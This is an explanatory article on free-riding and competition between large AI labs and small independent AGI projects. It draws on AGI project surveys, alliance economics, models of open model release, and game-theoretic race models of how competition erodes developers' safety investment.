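# Free-riding and competition between large AI labs and small independent AGI projects

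## Large labs, small projects and the free-rider problem

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, though definitions vary. In *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, an explainer for IBM, Bergmann and Downie (2024) require a system to match people on any cognitive task, and say that academics disagree on what would qualify. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper on regulating advanced AI, uses a somewhat less demanding definition, which requires human performance or better across a wide range of cognitive tasks.

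Researchers who pursued AGI under that name long worked at the margins of the field, many of them in universities, small firms and volunteer groups. They have held their own annual conference since 2008. Bloomberg Government's *Why All the Buzz About AGI?* (2025) recounts how this fringe idea became a rallying cry for the leading AI companies. Aguirre's *Who's Involved?* lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the firms that intend to build AGI or something beyond it, although Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, dislikes the term.

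Companies with billions of dollars and groups with almost no money work on the same problem, and each side uses what the other produces. The central question is whether developers with such unequal budgets can maintain a norm of sharing and restraint.

### Who is large and who is small

A large lab is a developer that can pay to train the most capable models of the day (frontier training) from its own revenue or with money from a very large backer. Examples are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Much of the cost is compute, the chips and running time needed to train and operate models. A small project is an independent group with far less money that aims to build AGI or develop methods for it. It may be a volunteer collective, a non-profit, an academic group or a start-up.

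Any claim about "small projects" has to say what they are being compared with. In December 2026 Discovery Loop, a company that former Google researchers founded to build AI that runs experiments, raised $1.2 billion in its first funding round, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop raises a $1.2B seed to automate research*. It is one of the neolabs, recent start-ups that put research first and raise large sums, mostly for compute, before they have a product. Palazzolo, in *Why Nvidia Keeps Backing Would-Be Competitors to OpenAI*, says these labs hope to outflank OpenAI and Anthropic. FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence* estimates that six leading neolabs have a tiny fraction of those two companies' capital, compute and talent. Discovery Loop is small compared with Anthropic, but it is enormous compared with a volunteer group.

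The line between large labs and small projects also moves over time. OpenAI and Anthropic raised a total of $5.3 billion between OpenAI's founding in 2015 and the launch of ChatGPT, according to Radical Ventures' *the rise of the neolab*. FutureSearch estimates that Safe Superintelligence, a neolab that still counts as a challenger, has already raised about $8 billion. Independence is also a matter of degree. Google, which owns a large lab, is a founding investor in Discovery Loop and rents it computing capacity.

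### How many projects there were

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a think tank, has twice tried to list every active AGI project in the world. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) found 45, and *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) found 72.

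Most of that increase came from better searching. The second team added Crunchbase, a database of start-ups, and GitHub, a site where programmers share code. When they looked back with the wider search, they found that at least 70 projects had been active in 2017. Their recount allows a fairer comparison across the three years:

| | 2017, first count | 2017, recount | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active projects | 45 | 70 | 72 |
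| At private companies | 11 | 32 | 39 |
| At academic institutions | 20 | 21 | 15 |
| With code openly online | 25 | 32 | 33 |
| With about five full-time staff or fewer | 13 | 28 | 30 |
| With dedicated work on safety | 13 | 16 | 18 |

Most of the apparent decline in openness between the first and last columns disappears when the last column is compared with the middle one, which includes projects that the first search missed. The share of projects with public code falls from more than half in the first column to less than half in the last, but the first search missed many small private companies, and most of the newly found projects kept their code closed. The shift from universities to companies remains after this correction. Fitzgerald and colleagues attribute the academic decline mainly to project leaders who left, often for other work in AI.

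The 2020 projects fell into three rough clusters: companies that paid attention to safety and said they wanted to benefit humanity, academic groups that wanted to advance knowledge and mostly did no visible safety work, and small private companies with assorted goals and no visible safety work. Academic projects were more likely to have public code (11 of 15) than projects at private companies (14 of 39). Although 45 projects were inside for-profit corporations, only three gave profit as a goal. The coders counted only explicit statements, so the count of three reflects what companies were willing to write on their websites.

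AGI projects already differed greatly in size in 2020. About 53 of the 72 projects fell into the two smallest size classes, which ran up to about 15 full-time people, and the smallest appeared to be one person's hobby. Four had roughly 50 or more people: OpenAI, DeepMind and two brain-simulation projects in Lausanne, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project. The largest project had over 100 times the staff of the smallest. The surveyors warned that headcount is a weak proxy for the ability to build AGI. Two of the four largest projects were also academic ventures that would not count as large labs today.

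Some of the projects also had ties to one another. Marcus Hutter, who led the AIXI project at the Australian National University, was on leave at DeepMind, and DeepMind and OpenAI worked together on safety research. Fitzgerald and colleagues took such ties as a sign that the community was at least partly pursuing common goals. However, the projects found in the wider search had fewer ties, so the field seemed close-knit partly because the better-connected projects were easier to find.

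Both counts are lower bounds, because the surveyors relied on public information and searched mainly in English. The 2017 count missed six active projects that became visible only later, and the 2020 count may have missed a similar number. A further 39 groups claimed to work on AGI but showed little sign of doing so, which suggests that the label had some value as advertising. The largest gap comes from the surveyors' decision to leave out groups that worked only on deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, unless a group explicitly said that it was trying to build AGI. There were too many of these groups to examine one by one. Today's large labs rely on deep learning. Anthropic was founded in 2021, after both surveys, so it appears on neither list.

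The GCRI figures are therefore out of date, and no later survey using the same method seems to exist. The closest is a partial count from 2026 by Radical Ventures, an investment firm, which counts more than 40 neolabs and says they have raised $40 billion. The firm owns stakes in several of the companies it describes, including World Labs and Decart, so it has an interest in the market doing well. Its count also omits projects without venture capital, including most university groups and all hobbyists.

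### A published training method

Economists call something a public good if people can use it without using it up and it is hard to exclude anyone from using it. A published training method fits this definition well. Suppose a volunteer group spends $300,000 finding a way to train a model of a given quality with 10% less compute (the figures are invented). The group's own training budget is $1 million, so the method saves it $100,000, leaving a net loss of $200,000. The group publishes the method anyway, and a large lab that spends $1 billion a year on training uses it to save $100 million.

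That $100 million is a spillover, a benefit that one developer's research gives to others who did not pay for it. Spillovers are a normal result of open science and are not wrong in themselves. Free-riding is narrower. It means benefiting from a shared good without contributing a fair share of its cost. If the lab publishes methods of its own, or pays for the group's next project, few people would call it a free-rider. If it takes the method and gives nothing back, there is some basis for the charge. The harm comes later, when the volunteers decide that they cannot afford to lose another $200,000. The next method then goes undiscovered, and the lab misses a saving it would gladly have paid for.

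In practice, a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and the lab may have to spend heavily to find out. That spending is a contribution of a kind, but only if the lab publishes the result.

If the large lab makes the discovery instead, it recovers its costs at once from its own savings, so it has reason to do the research whether or not anyone else pays. It loses almost nothing by sharing the method with volunteers. But if it shares the method with another large lab that has the same budget, that rival also saves $100 million and the first lab loses its lead, even though the method remains as useful as before. A large lab may therefore stop publishing to keep its methods from other large labs, and small projects then lose access too.

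The definition depends heavily on "fair share", which is ambiguous when budgets are unequal. In experiments on cooperation, a player's endowment is the budget they start each round with. Suppose a group with an endowment of $1 million publishes all its work, and a lab with $1 billion publishes one-fiftieth of its work. The lab gives 20 times as much in dollars, but the group gives 50 times as much as a share of its endowment, so each can sincerely believe that it is the more generous.

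### Who rides on whom

Small projects free-ride on large labs when they use results they could never have funded themselves. They read the labs' papers and download open weights, the numerical parameters of a trained model that a developer releases so that others can run and modify it. Some also use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Reading an old paper does not harm the lab that published it, but a company that distils a lab's commercial model may end up selling a cheaper substitute.

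Large labs free-ride on small projects by using their published methods and open-source code, and by hiring their researchers. A university or volunteer group may spend years training a researcher whom a company then employs. The company pays the researcher a salary, but the project that loses its leader usually gets nothing. Large labs also gain more from the same percentage saving because they spend more.

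Either side can also free-ride on the other's safety work or restraint. A published safety technique is a public good like any other method, and copying it does not by itself put a developer ahead of the paper's author. Caution takes time, however, so a developer that ignores an agreed delay overtakes the others while still benefiting from whatever safety their patience provides. Fitzgerald and colleagues describe the result as a collective action problem in which the whole group gains if every project keeps a high safety standard, but each project gains by skimping on safety to arrive first.

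It is hard to tell from the survey how common such neglect was, because the coders could find no position on safety for 38 of the 72 projects in 2020. Some of these projects may have worked on safety in private, and a hobbyist without a capable system may have had little to make safe.

### What a collaborative norm could ask for

A collaborative norm is a shared expectation, without legal force, that developers publish, help one another or hold back together. People who call for "collaboration" in AI often treat these as the same thing, although a developer can meet one of these expectations without meeting the others.

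A developer that publishes its results gives them to everyone. The obvious reason not to publish is commercial, and the private companies in the GCRI data were indeed more closed. But developers also withhold work on principle. Fitzgerald and colleagues contrast two views of open-source AGI. Ben Goertzel, who leads the open projects OpenCog and SingularityNET, favours it because large corporations tend to concentrate wealth and influence government policy in their own favour. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that open code could be more dangerous, since it would give every competitor the same starting point and make the race closer. If Bostrom is right, a lab that stops publishing may be following a norm of restraint, even though it breaks the norm of openness.

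Mutual help is an exchange between particular partners, such as a loan of compute, a review of safety tests or a joint research project. The giver can choose the recipient and can stop helping, so free-riding is easier to punish than with a published paper. Inequality between the partners is a bigger obstacle than free-riding. A volunteer group has little that a large lab needs, apart from ideas the group has probably already published and people the lab can hire. The lab's help is therefore closer to patronage, and it lasts only as long as the lab stays interested.

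A single defector matters far more when developers agree to delay or forgo something they could do than when they agree to publish. If ten developers publish and five only read, the world still has the methods of those ten. But a pause by fourteen developers may achieve little beyond a change of leader if one capable developer keeps going. Restraint is also harder to observe, because outsiders can count papers but cannot easily tell that a company has decided not to start a training run. Small projects matter little to such an arrangement until cheap methods or released weights bring them near the frontier, at which point they become very important.

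The number of participants affects these norms differently. Fitzgerald and colleagues summarise research on collective action showing that small groups often cooperate better when close contact reduces free-riding and makes compliance easier to monitor, while large groups do better when success depends on total resources. By that reasoning, a pause is easiest among a handful of large labs that can watch one another, while a common stock of published methods gains from every additional contributor, however few resources they have.

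Several kinds of evidence bear on whether any of this can work between unequal developers. Models from economics and game theory identify when sharing or caution is worthwhile, but they cannot show how often those conditions occur. Experimenters have given people unequal amounts of money and measured how much they contributed, but the sums were far smaller than a training budget. Figures on compute, money and staff show how wide the gap between developers is. Citations, software and model weights can be traced from one developer to another, while reports of distillation depend more heavily on the word of the company that complains. Other evidence comes from the histories of individual small projects, the public statements in which each side describes the other, and existing agreements between developers, some of which are old enough to show whether they lasted.

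## Models of when a developer shares its work

Much of what is known about unequal contributions to a shared good comes from economists' work on military alliances. Countries of very different sizes want the same protection, each would prefer the others to pay for it, and no authority can make them contribute. *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) extended to countries an argument that Mancur Olson had already made about groups of individuals. A self-interested member weighs the cost of providing the good against its own benefit and ignores what the other members would gain. In a very large group, each member's benefit is usually so small that nobody pays. In a small group with one big member, that member may gain enough to pay for everything, and the rest get the good free.

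### The member with the most at stake

Suppose that a software tool for training models costs 50 to build and is worth 90 to a large lab and 10 to a small project (the figures are invented). The lab would gain 40 by building the tool alone and the project would lose 40, so only the lab builds it. If the lab then releases the tool, the project gains 10 without paying, and the lab has paid the whole cost for nine-tenths of the total benefit.

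The lab also stops building too early. An extra feature that costs 20 might be worth 18 to the lab and 4 to the project. It is worth 22 to them together, but the lab would lose 2 by paying for it alone, so it doesn't build the feature. If they split the cost in proportion to their benefits, the lab would pay about 16.4 and the project about 3.6, and both would gain. Olson and Zeckhauser show that members of a group acting independently provide the right amount only when they share the cost of each additional unit in this way.

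The lab cannot easily pressure the project into paying. If it carried out a threat not to build the tool, it would lose 40 and the project would lose 10. Olson and Zeckhauser conclude that the smaller ally usually has the advantage in such bargaining, because the larger one would lose more if it carried out its threat and has little to gain from so small a partner.

They illustrate the theory with two imaginary countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, which can buy defence at the same price but value it differently. Once they are allied, Big Atlantis buys only as much as it would have bought alone. Little Atlantis would have chosen less than that for itself, so it buys nothing. This result is extreme because it leaves out income effects. Free defence leaves Little Atlantis with more money, and it may spend some of that on more defence. Even then, Big Atlantis bears a disproportionate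 share of the burden. If it is twice as large as Little Atlantis and spends twice as much, it still values one more unit twice as highly, though the unit costs both the same. Either Big Atlantis will want to buy more or Little Atlantis will want to buy less.

Olson and Zeckhauser tested the prediction on the 14 NATO members for which they had 1964 figures. The United States spent 9% of its national product on defence and Luxembourg 1.7%. The rank correlation between the size of a country's economy and the share it spent was 0.49, where 1 would mean identical rankings. That is statistically significant, but there were many exceptions. Portugal, for example, had the second-smallest economy and spent the second-largest share, 7.7%.

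Alliance members contribute more, and the imbalance in contributions shrinks, when contributing also brings them private benefits. Olson and Zeckhauser cite Portugal, which was using troops against an independence movement in Angola while those forces also added to the alliance's strength. Later economists built private benefits into the joint product model, which Sandler (1993) surveys alongside the original model in *The Economic Theory of Alliances*. A small AI developer may likewise contribute far more than the original model predicts if open work brings it users, grants or jobs for its members.

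### When the receiver is also a rival

The alliance theory explains why a lab would build a tool, but not why it would share it. NATO could hardly defend Germany and France while leaving Belgium exposed, but a lab can keep a tool to itself.

Olson and Zeckhauser note that an ally is normally worse off when another ally falls to the enemy, whereas a company is often better off when a competitor goes bankrupt. To account for this, the tool example needs two more quantities. Let *d* be the business that the lab loses because others have the tool, and *r* what the lab gets back from releasing it, such as corrections to the code or applications from good engineers. The 50 is already spent, so it doesn't affect the decision. The lab releases the tool if *r* is greater than *d*. The lab and the project gain jointly if 10 + *r* is greater than *d*.

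If *d* is 6 and *r* is 2, the lab loses 4 by releasing the tool and the project gains 10. A licence fee between 4 and 10 would leave both better off. If *d* is 15, the lab loses 13, so no fee the project would accept could compensate it. Secrecy is then better for the two together, though customers may lose the lower prices that competition would have brought.

For a volunteer group that sells nothing, *d* is close to zero. But a lab that publishes openly cannot choose its readers, so it has to consider the loss from the most dangerous of them. Selective access avoids this problem if the lab can trust the recipients not to pass the work on.

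### A saving that grows with the budget

In this example the large lab supplies the tool, but a large lab can also benefit from a small project's work, as happened with the volunteer group's training method. Suppose a lab spends $10 billion a year on compute and a project spends $10 million. A method that makes compute 10% more productive gives the lab the equivalent of $1 billion in extra compute and the project the equivalent of $1 million, regardless of who found it.

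If the project can find the method for $200,000, it has a selfish reason to do so, because it gains $800,000 after costs. When it publishes, it gives the lab a benefit a thousand times as large as the project's, but the project is still better off than before, and neither side has behaved badly.

A more expensive idea puts the project back in the position of those volunteers. If the method costs $3 million to find, the project would lose $2 million on it. The lab would pay for the idea if it knew about it, but it can hardly judge the idea without hearing the details, and once it has heard them it may see no need to pay. A grant given before the work starts or a job for the researcher avoids this problem, although hiring the researcher may end the project.

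Secrecy also gives a small project little advantage in this example. If the project keeps the method to itself, its effective compute rises by 10%, but the lab still has about 900 times as much. If two labs had $10 billion each, the same 10% could decide which one is ahead. On these assumptions, a small project has much less competitive reason than a large lab to withhold a general improvement, unless it hopes to sell the improvement or attract investors with it.

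### What it takes to use outside research

The calculation so far assumes that any reader can use a published method immediately. Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, argue that this is rarely true. They define absorptive capacity as a company's ability to recognise the value of outside information, take it in and apply it commercially. This ability depends largely on what the company already knows, and companies acquire much of that knowledge by doing their own research.

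Their model has a simple structure:

New knowledge = own research + *a* × (rivals' spillovers + knowledge from outside the industry)

Here *a* is absorptive capacity, which rises with the company's own research. Research therefore benefits the company both by producing discoveries and by helping it learn from others.

Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, show that spillovers within an industry can raise total research spending, because a company must do research to benefit from everyone else's. Economists had generally expected spillovers to discourage research, since a company that cannot keep its results to itself earns less from them. Spending is more likely to rise when learning is difficult and when a rival's progress does little damage to the company's own profits. Greater damage strengthens the discouraging effect, so the harm from a rival's progress affects how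 much research companies do as well as how much of it they share.

Cohen and Levinthal tested their predictions on 1,719 business units in American manufacturing, using R&D spending figures from 1975 to 1977 and a survey of research managers. They could not observe the effect of ease of learning directly, so they examined how it altered the influence of other conditions on R&D spending. The mechanism is plausible for AI, but its size there cannot be inferred from estimates based on established manufacturers half a century ago.

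In AI, using outside research takes equipment as well as skill. A paper on coordinating 50,000 chips is of little use to a group with eight, however well the group understands it. A large lab can try dozens of published ideas, including those of small projects, and keep the few that work. On this account, the lab gets more from the same published papers, even before counting its larger savings.

Two things weaken that advantage. First, developers can make their work easier to use. Downloading a trained model takes far less expertise than training an equivalent one from a description, so a small project may gain more from one release of open weights than from many papers. Second, expertise can narrow an organisation's view. Cohen and Levinthal warn that people who share one specialised language may communicate well but fail to take in ideas from outside. A lab full of deep-learning specialists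 could overlook a good idea from an AGI project that uses a very different design.

They also describe a danger they call lockout. A company that does not invest in a field early may be unable to judge later developments in it, and may find that catching up is no longer worthwhile. A small project that relies entirely on other people's results could therefore be worse off in the long run.

### When a company gives its model away

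Habibi (2025), in *Open Sourcing GPTs*, models a company that can build a language model and then either give it away or charge for it. The company also owns some of the software applications that could use such a model, and its "size" is its share of them. Other producers own the rest, and in each period they choose either the company's model or a free open one, whichever leaves them more profit. The company is the only developer that makes strategic decisions, so it faces no competing lab.

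The company first looks at the quality of the best open model and decides whether to develop a new one, whose quality it cannot fully predict. If the new model is better than the open one, the company either releases it permanently or keeps it closed for another period and sets a price for access. Everyone then spends compute on fitting a model into their products, and this work improves the model for the next period. For a released model, the improvement is:

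*q*(next) = *q*(now) + *ψK*(company) + *φK*(others)

In this equation, *q* is quality, *K* is compute, and *ψ* and *φ* measure how effectively the company's and the outsiders' compute improves the model. If the company keeps its model closed, it loses the last term, and the compute of producers who use the free alternative improves that alternative instead.

Releasing its model therefore brings the company faster improvement but loses it income from access fees. When the model is only slightly better than the free one, producers would pay little for it, so the company gives up little by releasing it. The larger the lead, the more income it would give up. Habibi proves that if releasing and staying closed are equally valuable at some quality level, the company releases models below that level and keeps better ones closed. If outsiders' work is ineffective enough (a very low *φ*), the company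 keeps even a slightly better model closed.

The company's attitude to the open community changes at a similar point. It benefits from outsiders getting better at improving open models while its lead is small, but would prefer them to be worse at it once its lead is large, because they are improving its competitor. Habibi notes that a company with a large lead could have a reason to lobby for rules that hold open models back.

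A company gains the most from outside help, and so has the most reason to release its work, when it owns a moderate share of the applications. A company with few applications has little use for faster improvement and wants the access fees. One that owns most of them hardly needs outsiders, because it has far more compute than they do. Habibi believes that even the biggest technology companies are in the middle range. A company's share of applications is quite different from its training budget. OpenAI and Anthropic are large labs, but Habibi groups them with the start-ups that mostly keep their models closed, while Meta, which has many products of its own, has released more.

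Good open models also affect who builds new ones. Habibi assumes that the cost of a new model rises in proportion to the quality of the best open model. While open models are poor, both small and large companies can profit from developing a better one. Once open models are good, a better one costs too much for a company with few applications, and only large companies continue. The small company uses the free model instead, much as Little Atlantis relies on its ally's army. This applies to companies that seek profit, but a university or volunteer group may still build a model to learn how, or because it distrusts the company that supplies the free one.

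Habibi compared the theory with data on 86 models. A 10-point lead over the best open model on MMLU, a 100-point test of knowledge in many subjects, was associated with a 10 to 11 percentage point lower probability of open release. Models from Google, Meta and Microsoft were about 21 percentage points more likely to be open than models with similar leads from other for-profit developers. These are correlations, and three companies are too few to support a firm conclusion about company size.

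The theory also depends on outsiders doing useful work after a release. Meta released its LLaMA model to researchers in February 2023, and Habibi compared the GitHub activity of about 6,400 language-model researchers with that of 4,800 programmers on projects unrelated to AI. The researchers' activity rose by an estimated 40% to 140% relative to the comparison group, depending on the method and the period. The field was already busy that spring, and Habibi cautions against firmly attributing the increase to the release. For changes in public code alone, the increase was clear among academics but smaller and statistically indistinguishable from zero among industry researchers. Companies may therefore have used LLaMA without contributing much publicly in return, but the estimate is too imprecise to settle the matter.

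That result bears on Habibi's most doubtful assumption, that every producer who uses an open model automatically improves it for everyone else. His equations rule out free-riding among users, because nobody can download the model and keep their improvements private.

Meta handed PyTorch, a widely used software library for building neural networks, to the non-profit Linux Foundation. *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence* (Osborne 2024) reports that a study of the handover by Yue and Nagle found no net increase in activity. Meta contributed significantly less afterwards, chip manufacturers contributed more, and contributions from users such as app developers and cloud providers did not change. The chip manufacturers had a private reason to contribute, because their chips are worth more when PyTorch runs well on them. Osborne's own study of 43 donations of AI software to the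 foundation found that companies hoped to attract outside contributors, cut development costs and influence industry standards. The PyTorch case suggests that the hope of attracting outside contributors can fail.

Habibi's assumptions about rivalry also favor openness. The outside producers never compete with the company's own products, and the company can lose only access fees. If a second large lab could put the released model into a competing product, the company would have less to gain from release and would probably close its models at a smaller lead. Habibi also treats release as permanent, whereas in practice a company can release one model and keep its successor closed.

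### Papers, code, safety methods and capabilities

A profit-maximising company has no reason to ask whether sharing is good for anyone else. Bostrom considered that question in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), when most leading developers still published freely. He argues that the answer depends on what developers share and on whether one developer chooses to share or a rule or norm pushes all of them to.

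A lab that decides on its own to publish more probably speeds up research, since others can use its ideas and avoid repeating its work. The effect of a general norm of publishing is harder to assess, because developers who expect to give their ideas away may invest less in finding them. Bostrom lists several incentives that would survive. Copying takes time, so the discoverer keeps a head start. A company may own something that becomes more valuable when the idea spreads, as a mining company can profit from a new extraction technique even if its competitors copy it. Researchers also like to publish because it shows how good they are, so a lab that forbids publication may struggle to hire the best of them. Bostrom leaves open the empirical question of whether these incentives are strong enough to sustain investment.

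He worries that sharing scientific results and source code, above all, could make the race closer, and a leader with rivals close behind cannot easily pause for safety. The effect on small projects depends on which resource is scarce. If everyone has the same algorithms and progress depends on hardware, the richest developers win. If hardware is plentiful and only one last idea is missing, openness favours small groups. Suppose a lab has 100 times as many researchers as a project, and success requires two independent breakthroughs. If each side must make both alone, and both are unlikely in any given year, the lab's chance of success is roughly 10,000 times the project's. If the first breakthrough is already public, the lab's chance is only about 100 times the project's. With today's training budgets, hardware looks like the scarce resource, although a much cheaper training method could change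 that.

Bostrom regards openness about safety methods as clearly good, provided that it does not reveal too much else. Outsiders may be especially useful here because they have less incentive than the developer to believe that a system is safe. Since safety is a public good, volunteers may also care about it more than people who are paid to make the system powerful. Safety work is one thing besides cheaper training that a small project can offer a large lab.

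Sharing information about what a system can do and what its developer expects next gives governments and the public time to prepare, but it may also spur competitors on. Bostrom is more favourable to openness about goals and governance. Developers who expect to benefit from a rival's success have less reason to cut corners to beat it.

He also considers a developer that publishes freely while the stakes are low and stops when its systems become dangerous. This captures most of the early benefits of openness and avoids some of the later risks. But if the developer can stop whenever it likes, others can't rely on it to keep sharing. This is a serious problem for a small project that has given away its own work expecting something in return.

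Bostrom's categories do not include trained weights, which share features with several of those categories. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, argue that the benefits of open-source software may not carry over to the most capable models. Users can remove a released model's safeguards, the developer cannot recall it, and many users will never install a corrected version. Seger and colleagues recommend alternatives such as gradual release and supervised access for researchers. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness that depend on risk assessment and demonstrated safety.

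Misuse harms third parties, and neither the lab nor the project in the tool example would take that harm into account. The risk of misuse also makes a lab's motives harder to infer, because Habibi's profit-seeking company closes its models when they are far ahead of the open alternatives, and a lab worried about misuse would close its most capable models too. But a lab mainly concerned about misuse can still publish its safety methods and give trusted outsiders access to its models, while one mainly protecting its lead has reason to withhold anything that would help a competitor.

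## Models of a race between developers with unequal budgets

A developer in a race has to decide how fast to go as well as how much to share. Going faster improves its chance of finishing first but leaves less time to make the system safe, and an accident could hurt everyone, including developers that were careful. Economists and philosophers have built several models of this problem, but few represent a difference in budgets directly. Most give teams different skills, costs or starting positions, so their conclusions have to be adapted before they apply to a race between a volunteer group and a company with billions of dollars.

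### Skill, caution and the size of the lead

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) give each team a fixed capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*. Each team then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, the AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster for every team. Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds losing. When *e* is 0, a team does not care who builds a safe AI, and when *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

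Suppose that none of the *n* teams knows its own capability or any other team's. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *µ*. The cut also makes its AI more dangerous, which matters in the one case in *n* where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at a safety level of *µ*/(*en*), or at full safety if that exceeds 1. Teams therefore take more risks when there are more of them (higher *n*), when they dislike one another more (higher *e*), and when skill matters less (lower *µ*).

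Armstrong and colleagues also derive formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *µ* = 2 and *e* = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More knowledge makes the race more dangerous here, because a team that knows it is weak, or knows that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take more risks. The ranking of the last two rows can reverse when enmity is low. The effect of extra teams can also reverse. If skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own skill, having more teams makes it less likely that a weak team will win by taking big risks.

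The effect of inequality is clearest when every team has full information. The strongest team always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. If the lead is 0.3 and *e* is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. To overtake it, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.3, which would give it a 30% chance of a working AI. Losing is worth the same to the second team, because the leader has a 60% chance of success and the second team values a rival's success half as much as its own. It therefore gains nothing by overtaking, but it would gain if the leader were any more cautious.

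A third team far behind the other two has no effect on this calculation. Extra teams are dangerous in the model because each newcomer is as likely as any other team to be strong, so a bigger field tends to have a smaller gap between the top two teams. A volunteer group with a tiny budget does not have that equal chance, and it would matter only if it came close to the leader.

A leader that publishes its methods may let rivals narrow its lead. If *e* is 1 and publication cuts the lead from 0.6 to 0.2, the leader's safety level also falls from 0.6 to 0.2, which illustrates Bostrom's worry about a closer race. However, Armstrong and colleagues list shared technology, joint projects and mergers among the ways to reduce enmity. If publication also brought *e* below one-third, the leader in this example would be safer than before despite its smaller lead. How much goodwill publication creates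 is an empirical question outside the model.

### Why weaker teams drop out

Armstrong and colleagues take the number of teams as given. Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, ask which teams would enter at all. They use an all-pay contest, in which every participant pays for its research but only the winner gets the prize. A team's chance of winning is

*a* × own spending / (*b* + everyone's spending)

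where *a* is the best chance that its technology could ever give it and *b* reflects the difficulty of the research. Each team wants the highest possible chance of winning, provided that it doesn't expect to lose money.

Suppose the prize is worth 100, *b* is 20 for everyone, a large lab has an *a* of 0.8 and a small project has an *a* of 0.5 (the figures are invented). If the lab is alone, it keeps spending until it breaks even at 60, which gives it a 60% chance of winning. If the project then joined, each unit it spent would bring back at most 0.625 in expected winnings, so it stays out. It would avoid a loss only if total spending were 30 or less.

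Naudé and Dimitri call this break-even total the competition coefficient, *a*/*c* − *b*, where *c* is the cost of a unit of effort relative to the prize. Only the team with the highest coefficient enters, and several enter only if they tie. A second prize for partial success raises spending but doesn't by itself bring in teams with lower coefficients. Naudé and Dimitri find the small number of entrants reassuring because it should make the race easier to control. They estimated in 2018 that about half a dozen teams could seriously compete.

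The result depends heavily on whether the lab maximises profit or its chance of winning. A profit-maximising lab would spend only 20 if it were alone, which leaves room for the project to compete. The lab would then spend about 19 and the project about 11. A rich lab that cares about profit therefore tolerates small competitors that a lab determined to win would drive out. Total spending is also lower, at 30 instead of the 60 that a lab determined to win spends alone.

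Budgets don't limit anyone in this contest. A team can spend whatever it expects to recover, as if investors would always lend against a good idea, so the weak team drops out because its technology or its costs are worse. The model also cannot explain the many tiny projects in the GCRI surveys. Its break-even rule doesn't cover volunteers and academics who work for reasons other than profit, or neolab investors who pay for research in the hope of a later sale.

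### Why equal labs hurry

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, starts with labs that are already in the race and have equal compute. They all progress from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab uses a fixed 5% of its compute for safety research and chooses how to split the rest between making its models more capable and serving customers. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all of them own. Otherwise, one lab wins a commercial prize, and each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival by about 1.08.

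Slower development gives safety research more time, so in Gan's main scenario a month of delay reduces the total danger. Gan calls this reduction the value of a month, *V*, and works out how large it must be for a lab to accept the delay.

By arriving a month sooner, a lab gains *r*, the monthly discount rate, because early income is worth more than late income. It also improves its odds of winning the prize, which is worth *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N*. In this expression *N* is the number of labs, *κ* measures how much a head start affects the odds, and *π* is the prize's share of everything the labs have at stake. On the other side, the lab's own research accounts for only one *N*th of the industry's danger, so a month of delay by that lab alone removes only *V*/*N*. It slows down if *V*/*N* is at least as large as the two gains together. Multiplying through by *N* gives the racing hurdle:

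*V* ≥ *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

With three labs, Gan sets *r* at 0.25%, *κ* at 0.075 and *π* at one-half. The hurdle is then 0.75% plus 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. A rule that slowed every lab equally would leave their odds of winning unchanged and reduce the danger from all of them at once, so the hurdle would be only *r*, or 0.25% a month. In the model, racing labs use half their compute for capability research, finish in 18 months and have a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they use 0.06% of their compute for that research, finish in 69 months and have a 6% chance of catastrophe.

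These numbers describe a scenario, with the 18 months and the 75% taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs would spend half their compute on capability research and chose *κ* to produce that result, so the 8.3% is not evidence of how hard real labs race. If the danger at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the hurdle falls to 1.7%. That is still about seven times the hurdle under a common rule, so the direction of the result is more robust than its size.

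If one lab alone slows to the pace the common rule would set, its two rivals cut their research share only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the common rule achieves. Gan therefore expects that the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, which sets no limit on speed, will not slow the race.

The effect of adding labs depends on how one counts the danger. In the main version of Gan's model, the total danger at a given research share stays the same however many labs there are, so each lab accounts for a smaller part of it as labs are added. In the alternative version, every lab carries a fixed amount of danger, so each new lab adds to the total. The table's last column applies Gan's formula for the alternative version to the same figures, and the other columns are for the main version.

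| Equal labs | Racing hurdle per month | Compute spent on capability research | Time taken | Chance of catastrophe | Hurdle if each lab adds its own danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% | 7.5% |
| Three | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% | 8.3% |
| Four | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% | 8.0% |

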